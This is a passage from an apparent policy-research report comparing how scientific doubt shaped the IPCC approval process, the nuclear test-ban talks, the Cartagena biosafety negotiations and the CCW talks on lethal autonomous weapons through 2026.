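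Governments have sometimes turned against a report after approving it. The Like-Minded Developing Countries disputed the standing of the sixth assessment report even though governments had approved its summaries by consensus. The United States also approved those summaries, but left the organisation after a change of president.

On this evidence, approval works well for a short list of basic findings that governments might otherwise deny, such as the cause of warming, but badly for findings that point towards a particular industry or group of countries, because one determined objector can get those softened or removed. The records may understate the loss, since authors who expect an objection can leave a sentence out of the draft, and reporters then have no dispute to record.

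The IPCC's procedure would also be slow for AI. Its two main rounds of review normally take 16 weeks together, and governments meet to approve the text line by line only after that. On the fastest estimate, the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles in four months, which is only slightly longer than the reviews take. Governments could shorten the reviews, but India, Kenya and others already say that IPCC reviews are too demanding for countries with few specialists, and shorter ones would be even harder for those countries.

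## Case histories: nuclear test detection and genetically modified organisms

Climate science was already mature when the records that Hai coded began. Two other negotiations took place while the relevant science was still new, and both left good archives. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban nuclear tests when hardly anyone knew how to detect an underground one. In the late 1990s, more than 130 governments negotiated trade rules for genetically modified (GM) crops that farmers had just begun to plant on a large scale. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether governments raised scientific doubts to serve their interests or formed their positions because of those doubts.

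### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Demands for a test ban grew out of fear of radioactive fallout, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. The American government would not sign a ban without a way to detect violations. The Soviet government suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies.

Tests in the air or the ocean give off sound, radio signals or radioactive debris that other countries can detect. A deep underground test traps its debris, which leaves only seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. RAINIER, a small American test in Nevada in September 1957, was the first underground nuclear test to contain all its debris. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT. Roughly ten earthquakes a day produce waves about as large as RAINIER's, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards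 and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT).

A monitoring network therefore has to detect an event and then identify it. In 1958 experts accepted only one method of identification, "first motion", which is the direction the ground first moves at each station. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake it should first move down at some stations, so a clear downward first motion rules out a bomb. Background noise easily hides the first motion of a small event, and the experts wanted strong signals from at least five well-placed stations, so a network needs its stations closer together to identify smaller bombs.

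The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had at first refused such a meeting because he considered a test ban a political question. He then agreed, apparently on the understanding that a treaty would follow, but the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the American one consisted of scientists, with three fairly junior State Department observers.

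Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 control posts, supported by ordinary earthquake stations. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested raising the target to five kilotons, which cut the number by about three-quarters, to between 160 and 170 posts on land, plus ten ships. Everyone accepted a system based on his plan. However, seismologists could not determine whether a country could tolerate secret tests of under five kilotons.

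Even this network would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that looked as if they might be bombs of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit those sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban*, each team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference released by the CIA, Scoville noted that the Soviets generally made detection look easy while Western delegates dwelt on the difficulties. Both sides' technical claims suited their governments. A Soviet Nobel laureate amused the Western scientists by suggesting that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviet delegates also gave way when the evidence was against them. After Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of how far the sound of a nuclear test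 travels, the Soviets accepted much shorter ranges than they had proposed. They also accepted inspections in principle, and sampling flights over their territory in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board.

Scoville concluded that the Soviets feared spying and had no plan to cheat. They had pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton tests, whereas a government planning secret tests would have preferred a less sensitive one. He predicted that they would openly abandon a moratorium before any new tests, as they did in 1961.

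### New data and a big hole

The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower proposed treaty talks "on the basis of the experts' report". He offered to stop testing for a year once talks began on 31 October, and all three countries hurried to test before then. The American series, HARDTACK II, included underground explosions in Nevada. Their strongest seismic signals were only about 60% as large as the experts' figures implied, and the first motion was also harder to see.

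Weaker signals mean that a bomb of a given size resembles a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. American seismologists now thought that what the Geneva experts had said about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20 kilotons. Estimates of the number of ambiguous earthquakes rose sharply and later fell to almost nothing:

| Estimate | Ambiguous earthquakes a year | Size and area |
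|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20 to 100 | Five kilotons or more, all continents |
| Carl Romney, US Air Force seismologist, 1959 | 700 to 3,000 | Five kilotons, worldwide |
| Romney, 1959 | 100 to 500 | Five kilotons, Soviet Union and China |
| US research programme, 1962 | 10 to 15 | Then thought to equal about 20 kilotons or more, Soviet Union |
| Knowledge by the early 1970s | About 0 | Five kilotons, Soviet Union and China |

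The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting on 30 December 1958 at which American officials discussed the new data. James Fisk, who had chaired the American experts in Geneva, thought the data much more reliable than RAINIER's but warned that more tests could move the estimates in either direction. The group agreed that it had to reopen the question. Nobody in the memorandum treats the data as a pretext, although the meeting was secret and the officials had little reason to pretend to one another.

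The doubt about detecting underground tests was genuine, and it was also convenient for officials who wanted to keep testing. Officials drew different conclusions from it. The president's science advisers listed five options, including better instruments, smarter use of inspections, a ban on only the larger underground tests, and no ban at all. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, wanted to ban atmospheric tests first and leave underground tests for later. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, agreed that if the talks broke down, it would look better for them to fail over controls than over disarmament.

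Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data, saying the seismometers were not the type the Geneva experts had specified. The Americans replied that theirs had performed better than the specified type in a study of small chemical explosions.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then raised a problem that better seismometers would not solve. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which produces strong waves. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the walls flex and spring back, and Latter calculated that this could make the signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold drop in apparent yield more likely, which would still make a 50-kiloton bomb look like a five-kiloton one. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to get around it.

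Experts from the three countries met again in late 1959 as Technical Working Group II, where Hans Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory. Bethe was a physicist who strongly favoured a test ban, so it is difficult to dismiss the theory as sabotage. He later wrote that the Russians "seemed stunned". They eventually accepted the theory in principle but saw no proof that it could work in practice.

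The group also disagreed about which seismic readings to average when estimating the size of the Nevada explosions. Seismic waves arrive weakly at distances of about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres because a layer deep in the Earth spreads them out. The Americans included readings from this "shadow zone", and the Soviets wanted to leave them out. Including them made the explosions look smaller, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet objection one of the more substantial ones, although it also helped the Soviet case for few inspections.

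Finally, the experts disagreed about what should trigger an inspection. The Soviets wanted inspections only where an event showed positive signs of an explosion. The Western delegates replied that no such signs existed, so any event that nobody could show to be an earthquake had to count as suspicious. The same seismogram could therefore lead to an inspection under the Western rule but not under the Soviet one. The group could not agree on a joint statement, and each delegation attached its own views to the report.

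### How the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests that produced a seismic signal of at least magnitude 4.75. It also wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold and a joint research programme, but not the inspections.

Neither side knew how large an explosion the limit would allow. American experts thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 or 20 kilotons, but it later turned out to be about 10 at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carried seismic waves better. The rule would have restricted Soviet tests far more tightly than American ones. An early clue came in March 1960, when the Soviets reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced waves as strong as a five-kiloton test in Nevada. Latter did not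 accept the claim because the Soviets had supplied no details to confirm it.

By 1962 American research had reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the United States began to ask for fewer inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year and Khrushchev offered two or three, but they never agreed on a number.

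Politics as well as technical doubt kept the Americans and Soviets apart on inspections. Better data moved the Americans closer to the Soviet position, but the Soviet position shifted for reasons that had little to do with seismology. The Soviets offered three inspections in 1961, argued in 1962 that none were necessary, and then returned to two or three. They saw any inspector as a possible spy, however good the instruments were. Kennedy also needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which a treaty with few inspections probably could not have won.

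The negotiators avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving those tests out of the treaty. In July 1963 they took a Western draft from the previous year and within ten days agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no inspections or control posts, since each country could monitor such tests from outside the others' territory. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Fallout declined greatly, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades and continued to develop weapons.

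Those tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. First motion proved very unreliable, but when an earthquake and an explosion sent equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves were on average more than six times as large. By the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of wave had brought monitoring up to the standard the Americans wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have worked down to magnitude 3, not just magnitude 4.

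Blaming the experts of 1959 for not knowing this would be unfair, because they had very few explosions to study. Their worry about cheating was also reasonable. Doubt was a major reason the talks stalled in 1959, but by 1963 the Soviet fear of spies and the American wish to keep testing mattered more.

### Joint trials before a treaty

The Soviet and American governments agreed on joint research in 1960, but they disagreed over small nuclear explosions that the Americans wanted to use for calibration. The Soviets demanded safeguards against using the explosions to develop weapons, and the US Defense Department did plan to combine some of them with studies of weapons effects. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the Americans postponed the explosions indefinitely.

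A later effort avoided that problem by focusing on how to share recordings. On 22 July 1976, after a proposal from Sweden, the multilateral disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members were mostly seismologists. Its job was to design a way for countries to detect and identify seismic events together, and it had no power to decide whether a ban was desirable. In 1984, when relations between Washington and Moscow were bad, the group adopted its third report unanimously (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). By August 1991 it had held 32 sessions (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

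The group held large technical trials in which participating countries sent seismic data from their own stations for joint analysis. The third, GSETT-3, overlapped with the treaty negotiations. Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) drew lessons from the trial for the permanent system while diplomats were still working on the treaty text. The diplomats' mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, instructed them to take the group's work into account.

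The treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney had suggested. Fifty send data continuously and the other 120 supply it on request. The first 50 alone can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

The end of the Cold War probably did more than the trials to make that treaty possible. The group had worked for well over a decade without producing one, and it could not have stopped governments from wanting to test weapons. But when governments were ready to negotiate, they already had a tested design and specialists who had worked together for years. The trials also did not settle the politics. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents again questioned whether it could be verified, and it has never entered into force.

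### The same safety studies, read two ways

The dispute over GM crops concerned possible harm to wildlife, health and farming. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of these crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999. In 1998, the United States, Argentina, Canada and Australia had nearly all of the land planted with GM crops. Together with Chile and Uruguay, they formed the Miami Group, which wanted as few restrictions on trade as possible.

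Many safety evaluations relied on a principle called substantial equivalence. If the characteristics researchers measure in a GM food match those of its conventional counterpart, regulators treat the two as equally safe. *Advance Informed Agreement* (Gupta, 2001) describes how experts disagreed about this principle. A consultation by the UN's food and health agencies concluded in 2000 that no alternative would give better assurance of safety. Critics in *Nature* called the principle "pseudo-scientific" because it gave companies an excuse to avoid biochemical and toxicological tests. An exporter could cite a study that found no difference as evidence of safety, and an importer could reply that the researchers had not looked for the harms that mattered.

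The sides also disagreed about what could justify refusing an import. The Miami Group and the biotechnology industry wanted "sound science" to be the only basis for refusal, because they feared that a looser standard would let governments protect their own farmers. One American delegate complained that the precautionary approach was so open "that you can drive a truck through it". The European Union accepted scientific risk assessment but wanted the right to act before the evidence was complete. Most developing countries wanted to consider social and economic effects as well, such as dependence on foreign companies for seed.

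Winickoff, Jasanoff and colleagues (2005) argued that risk assessment depends on values and policy judgements. If so, the Miami Group's test was less neutral than it sounded, since somebody still had to decide which harms to study. But the Miami Group had a fair point that an exporter cannot show a ban is unjustified without some shared standard of evidence.

### What negotiators agreed in Montreal

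Talks on the Cartagena Protocol, which began in 1996 under the UN biodiversity convention, broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000) traces the collapse largely to a dispute over trade. The Miami Group wanted a narrow treaty subject to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and the American delegation preferred no deal to a bad one.

Governments tried again in Montreal in January 2000. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000), the chair, Colombia's environment minister Juan Mayr, put off the precautionary principle until delegates had dealt with the core issues of which products to cover and how the treaty would fit with trade law. No new study settled these issues. Negotiators exempted many medicines for humans from the treaty. They also exempted GM crops shipped for food, animal feed or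 processing, which made up the vast majority of the trade, from its strictest procedure. Exporters of these crops would only have to declare that shipments "may contain" GM organisms, although importers could still refuse them. In return, the Miami Group accepted precaution in the main text.

The strict procedure applies mainly to seeds and other living organisms that an importer intends to release into the environment. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) requires the exporter to notify the importing country before the first shipment. The country then has 270 days to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline, and its silence does not count as consent. It must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional approval.

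Article 10.6 contains the precaution clause. "Lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge" about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" a country from taking a decision to avoid or reduce that harm. The clause allows caution without requiring it. It also resembles two older texts closely enough for each side to read it as a version of the one it preferred:

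| Text | When a country may act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Damage could be serious or irreversible, and certainty is incomplete | Measures should be cost-effective |
| WTO agreement on food, plant and animal safety, Article 5.7 (1994) | Scientific evidence is insufficient | Measures are provisional; the country must seek more evidence and review them within a reasonable time |
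| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10.6 (2000) | Knowledge of the extent of possible harm is insufficient | The decision must follow the Protocol's rules on risk assessment |

The EU and environmental groups celebrated the clause as the first precautionary principle in the operative part of a global environmental treaty. The Miami Group said it allowed only what trade law already allowed. Gupta thought the text could support the Miami Group's reading, partly because referring to uncertainty about the "extent" of a harm may imply that a country must first have evidence that the harm exists.

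The preamble leaves the relation to trade law equally open. It states that the Protocol does not change any country's rights under existing agreements, but also that the Protocol is not subordinate to them. Delegates with opposite instructions could both accept this wording, but an importer and an exporter in a later dispute would still not know which treaty prevailed.

### The WTO panel

In practice, the EU had stopped approving new GM products, and several member states had banned products the EU had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, which formed a panel in March 2004. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, noted that panels normally finish within six months. This one did not publish its report, which ran to almost a thousand pages, until September 2006.

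The panel found that the halt in approvals had led to undue delay, which was a procedural fault. It was stricter about the national bans. The WTO (2006) summary describes them as not based on proper risk assessments and therefore presumably lacking sufficient scientific evidence. The EU's own scientific advisers had assessed the products and judged them safe enough to approve. The panel reasoned that if the advisers could carry out an assessment, the evidence was not "insufficient" in the sense of Article 5.7, so the member states could not use that article to justify their bans.

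A scientist may think the evidence good enough for an assessment and still see large gaps in it, for example about effects that appear only after many years. The panel's approach gave such gaps little legal weight. It did treat Article 5.7 as an independent right and not as an exception to the normal rules (Oliva 2006). This should help a cautious government, because the complainant has to show that the right does not apply. But Vecchione argued in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence* that in practice a defending government still had to prove that sufficient evidence was missing, which is much harder than pointing to a study.

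The panel ruled on whether European governments had followed WTO rules. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, so the ruling gave people who distrusted GM food no reason to trust it. The panel also did not apply the Cartagena Protocol's precaution clause, because none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol.

### Which came first, the doubt or the interest?

Countries' positions on GM crops closely matched their trade interests. The countries that grew almost all of these crops wanted a narrow treaty, while the EU, which grew very few, stressed scientific uncertainty. The EU also applied this argument selectively. Developing countries wanted the Protocol to cover products made from GM organisms because their environmental effects were uncertain, but the EU and the Miami Group both opposed this. The industrial countries were especially keen to exclude medicines.

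The timing favours public doubt over trade protection as the explanation for European policy on GM organisms. The EU adopted its first rules in 1990, several years before farmers grew GM crops on a large scale and before there was much trade to protect. Food scares such as mad cow disease had also taught Europeans to distrust official assurances. Doubt therefore came before the trade dispute, although trade interests may later have influenced how governments used it.

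The rules of debate can hide a country's main concerns. Gupta found that India's main concerns about importing GM crops were social and economic, but that in the international talks it cited risks to biodiversity and health because those were the arguments other governments would consider. More studies of those risks would not have addressed India's main concerns.

Campaigners believed that evidence had led to a better protocol during the delay between Cartagena and Montreal. Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, credited the stronger text to public concern driven by mounting proof of hazards. Later research has not supported that view on health. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, report that decades of studies converged on the conclusion that approved GM crops pose no greater health risk than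 conventional ones. The debate now often concerns ethics, economics and governance. They contrast this consensus with AI, where scientists do not yet agree on what the technology is or what effects it can have. If AI followed the same path, agreement on safety would still leave governments with plenty to argue about, as Hai would expect.

### Comparing the four remedies

Narrowing the scope was the quickest remedy in both negotiations, because governments can leave out a disputed subject without agreeing on the facts. But they may leave out the most important part, as they did with underground tests in 1963 and, largely, with food shipments in 2000. Narrowing the scope can also remove the pressure to return to the subject. After fallout declined, governments took about 30 years to finish a comprehensive ban.

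Joint experiments suit questions that measurements can resolve, such as how small an explosion a network can detect. They could not have determined how many foreign inspectors Khrushchev should admit or how much India should depend on foreign seed companies. A precaution rule is more useful for such questions because it establishes who may decide while the facts remain uncertain, but each decision can restart the argument. A tribunal can end a particular case if governments have accepted its authority beforehand, but it answers the legal question put to it, which may be quite different from the scientific one.

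Two cases are enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. In 1958, experts agreed on a monitoring system and the comprehensive treaty still failed, so agreement among experts does not guarantee a treaty. The number of ambiguous earthquakes fell from hundreds to about zero as research continued, so more study does not always widen a dispute. The two cases cannot show how often either outcome occurs, because both negotiations are well known partly for their bitter technical disputes, and historians pay less attention to talks in which experts quietly agreed.

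The effects of the remedies also cannot be separated from those of other events. The 1963 treaty followed a nuclear crisis, the 1996 treaty followed the end of the Cold War, and European consumers turned against GM food during the Protocol talks. Neither case involved a large company like DuPont in the ozone talks, which faced regulation but expected to sell the alternative, so the two cases offer little guidance on what happens when a threatened industry has a reason to want a treaty.

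## Case history: the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing rules for one AI technology, lethal autonomous weapons systems, in Geneva since 2014. These weapons pick out and attack targets without a person approving each one. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Like the IPCC, the CCW works by consensus.

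In 2016 the CCW's members decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and is open to every member. The UN Panel cannot give it a scientific assessment because the Panel's mandate excludes military AI. In 2019 the group agreed on general principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons. But the CCW's 2021 review conference ended without progress towards binding rules, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked them.

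### Six definitions of an autonomous weapon

For years the delegations could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. This seemingly technical question was also political, because a treaty restricts only the weapons that meet its definition. Each government therefore had a reason to check which of its own weapons a proposed wording would cover.

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, over a battlefield. It circles for up to an hour, compares its camera images with a stored profile of a tank, and dives onto the first match. Nobody approves the target, but the crew can call off the attack by radio. The software does not learn in flight. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, has worked in roughly this way since the 1990s.

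| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does it cover the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| British armed forces, 2017 | It can understand "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, acts without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, attacks regardless of target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No: the crew can stop it, it looks for tanks, and it does not learn |
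| Russia, 2019 | It is an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that works without any operator | Probably not, since a munition is ordnance |
| US Defense Department, 2023 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets with no further human intervention | Yes, unless the profile counts as a target group that a person has selected |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Its parts form a "functionally integrated" whole that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator | Yes: setting the target's parameters in advance makes no difference |
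| Expert group's report, September 2026 | Its parts, "operating together", are capable of doing this in a way that results in loss of life | Yes, on the chair's reading |

China's definition excludes almost every weapon an army might want to buy. Existing law forbids weapons that attack regardless of their target, and few commanders would want one they could not stop. In April 2018 China also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have restricted it very little.

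Governments can also have a legitimate reason to prefer narrow definitions. Conn et al. (2025) describe autonomous capabilities as "ubiquitous" in modern weapons, from navigation to identifying targets. Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and a ban with a broad definition could prohibit those guns. Supporters of a treaty responded with a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments could then accept a broad definition without giving up every weapon it covered.

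Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on a few words. The United States classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An American official could argue that "tanks in this area" is such a group. The expert group faced the same problem in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his interpretation on record just before the group adopted its report. He said a specific group of targets meant one that the personnel had themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The expert group's definition still covered a system that chose its targets from within a class.

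In den Bosch also said that the definition depended on what a system was capable of doing. The group had considered defining these weapons by purpose or primary function but decided against it. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defined the weapons by purpose. It banned only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep lasers that measure distance, even if these could injure an eye. Defining a weapon by its purpose makes a ban easier to accept, but it also lets a government keep a weapon by describing it differently.

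The new definition may be too broad. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", the wording it replaced, though In den Bosch thought the two phrases meant the same thing. In a network of sensors and weapons, a different sensor may find the target each time, so it is not always possible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

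### Law, prediction and control

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that this law already covered AI weapons and that autonomy could reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, disagrees, especially about weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers.

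Technical experts gave delegates conflicting advice from the start. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day follow the law better than soldiers do, because machines feel no fear or anger and need not protect themselves. Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, replied that machines could not reliably tell combatants from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain. Both could be right, because Arkin was talking mainly about what future research might achieve and Sharkey about what machines could do at the time.

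AI systems have become far better at recognising objects since then, but this does not settle the legal question. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an attacker must verify each particular object before striking it. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that an object a sensor has found is a launcher. The makers of the munition could measure how often it mistakes other vehicles for tanks, but the law of war sets no acceptable error rate, so even with better tests governments would still have to decide how many mistakes to accept.

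They also disagree about whether anyone can predict what such weapons will do. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". The munition's crew would know that it would hit something that looked like a tank, in a certain area and within the hour, but not which object. A general and the ICRC could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as predictable.

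Every delegation accepts some form of human control. Austria wants humans always to remain in control, Russia wants each state to choose its own methods, and Türkiye says control need not be constant or direct. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It suggested limits on an operation's area, duration, types of target and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A munition could meet all of these conditions and still destroy a tank that nobody had seen.

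On a strict reading, a clause requiring people to review each target might have ruled out all autonomous weapons, since a weapon that waits for a person to approve its target is hardly autonomous. This may help explain why the clause met so much resistance.

### Three years of drafting and a last day behind closed doors

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). France and Germany were among them but Britain was not, as the campaign group Article 36 noted in *UK stays mute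 as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Article 36 thought a veto by Russia, the United States or others was close to likely.

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a new version. He had removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law of war. He said some delegations had objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened obligations states already had. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea supported the text, and Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and said further deletions would put the whole package at risk.

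More deletions followed the next day. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. Neither government responded to the newspaper. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

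| In earlier drafts | In the September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Human control should ensure compliance with international law in general | Only with the law of war |
| Restrictions apply to design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
| Users should give due regard to ethical considerations | No reference to ethics |
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of these terms |
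| People review targets that AI has identified before an attack | No such requirement |

Delegations that had called the previous day's text a minimum still accepted the weaker one. Under a consensus rule, a government that wants an agreement cannot easily carry out a threat to walk away, because a failed meeting suits its opponents. The report also kept some of what the majority wanted. It defined the weapons, stated that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricted systems that could not comply. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

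The group ended up with a broad definition and weak duties. The two may have been connected, because a government will more readily admit that a rule covers its weapons if the rule requires little of it. The definition alone would suggest that supporters of regulation had done well.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September 2026, 76 states supported starting negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should happen next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposed mandate changed during the week:

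1. A clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
4. That night, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
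5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates saw a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

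Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold, who wants binding rules, complained that the outcome lets Russia and the United States veto any future move towards them. Both countries would have had that veto under a stronger mandate too, because any protocol would still have needed consensus. The more immediate loss was the 2028 deadline for a binding text.

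Opponents have no veto in the UN General Assembly, which has passed a series of resolutions on the same weapons. Its disarmament committee approved the first by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2023, the second by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and the third by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third urged the CCW group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

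These resolutions are not binding, and voting for consultations does not commit a state to joining a treaty. But the Assembly could start treaty negotiations without the CCW, or a group of states could start their own. One group did so for anti-personnel mines after the CCW failed to ban them, and concluded a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have strict rules and a clear definition, but the countries whose weapons most worry its supporters might not join.

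### Delay or unsettled concepts?

Many campaigners believe that a few governments have used arguments over definitions to gain time while they build the weapons. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, blamed a minority of states for the lack of progress halfway through the group's mandate. Another explanation is that governments did not yet understand the subject well enough to write law about it. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes the long failure to agree on a definition partly to policymakers' struggle to conceptualise their own concerns. It also cites distrust between states and a tendency to treat a treaty as the only thing worth discussing.

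Unsettled concepts probably explain part of the delay. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still found significant differences over the definition and human control, even after a productive meeting. Some positions also changed. China welcomed the September 2026 report, whose definition covers far more than China's 2018 list did. Discussion may have narrowed the differences, or China may simply not have minded a broad definition in a text with no legal force.

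This explanation works less well for November 2026, when Russia still refused to negotiate even though the delegations had agreed on a definition. Russia had welcomed the report in September but said in the same speech that its position on regulation had not changed. Türkiye also accepted the definition but insisted that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

Confusion about terms is also a poor explanation for the American deletions. The US Defense Department has had its own definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, and its 2020 principles for military AI require systems to be "traceable" and "reliable". The deletions removed both qualities from the international text. The United States could reply that it interprets its own principles and can change them, whereas rival governments would interpret an international rule and accuse the United States of breaking it. This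 is a serious argument against accepting a legal obligation, but it does not depend on doubt about the technology.

Technical doubt was probably a minor obstacle to a treaty by the end. Russia and the United States openly preferred existing law or voluntary norms, so they had no need to disguise their opposition as uncertainty. The earlier years are harder to judge, because a government that wanted to delay and one that was unsure would both have asked for more discussion of how to define autonomous weapons.

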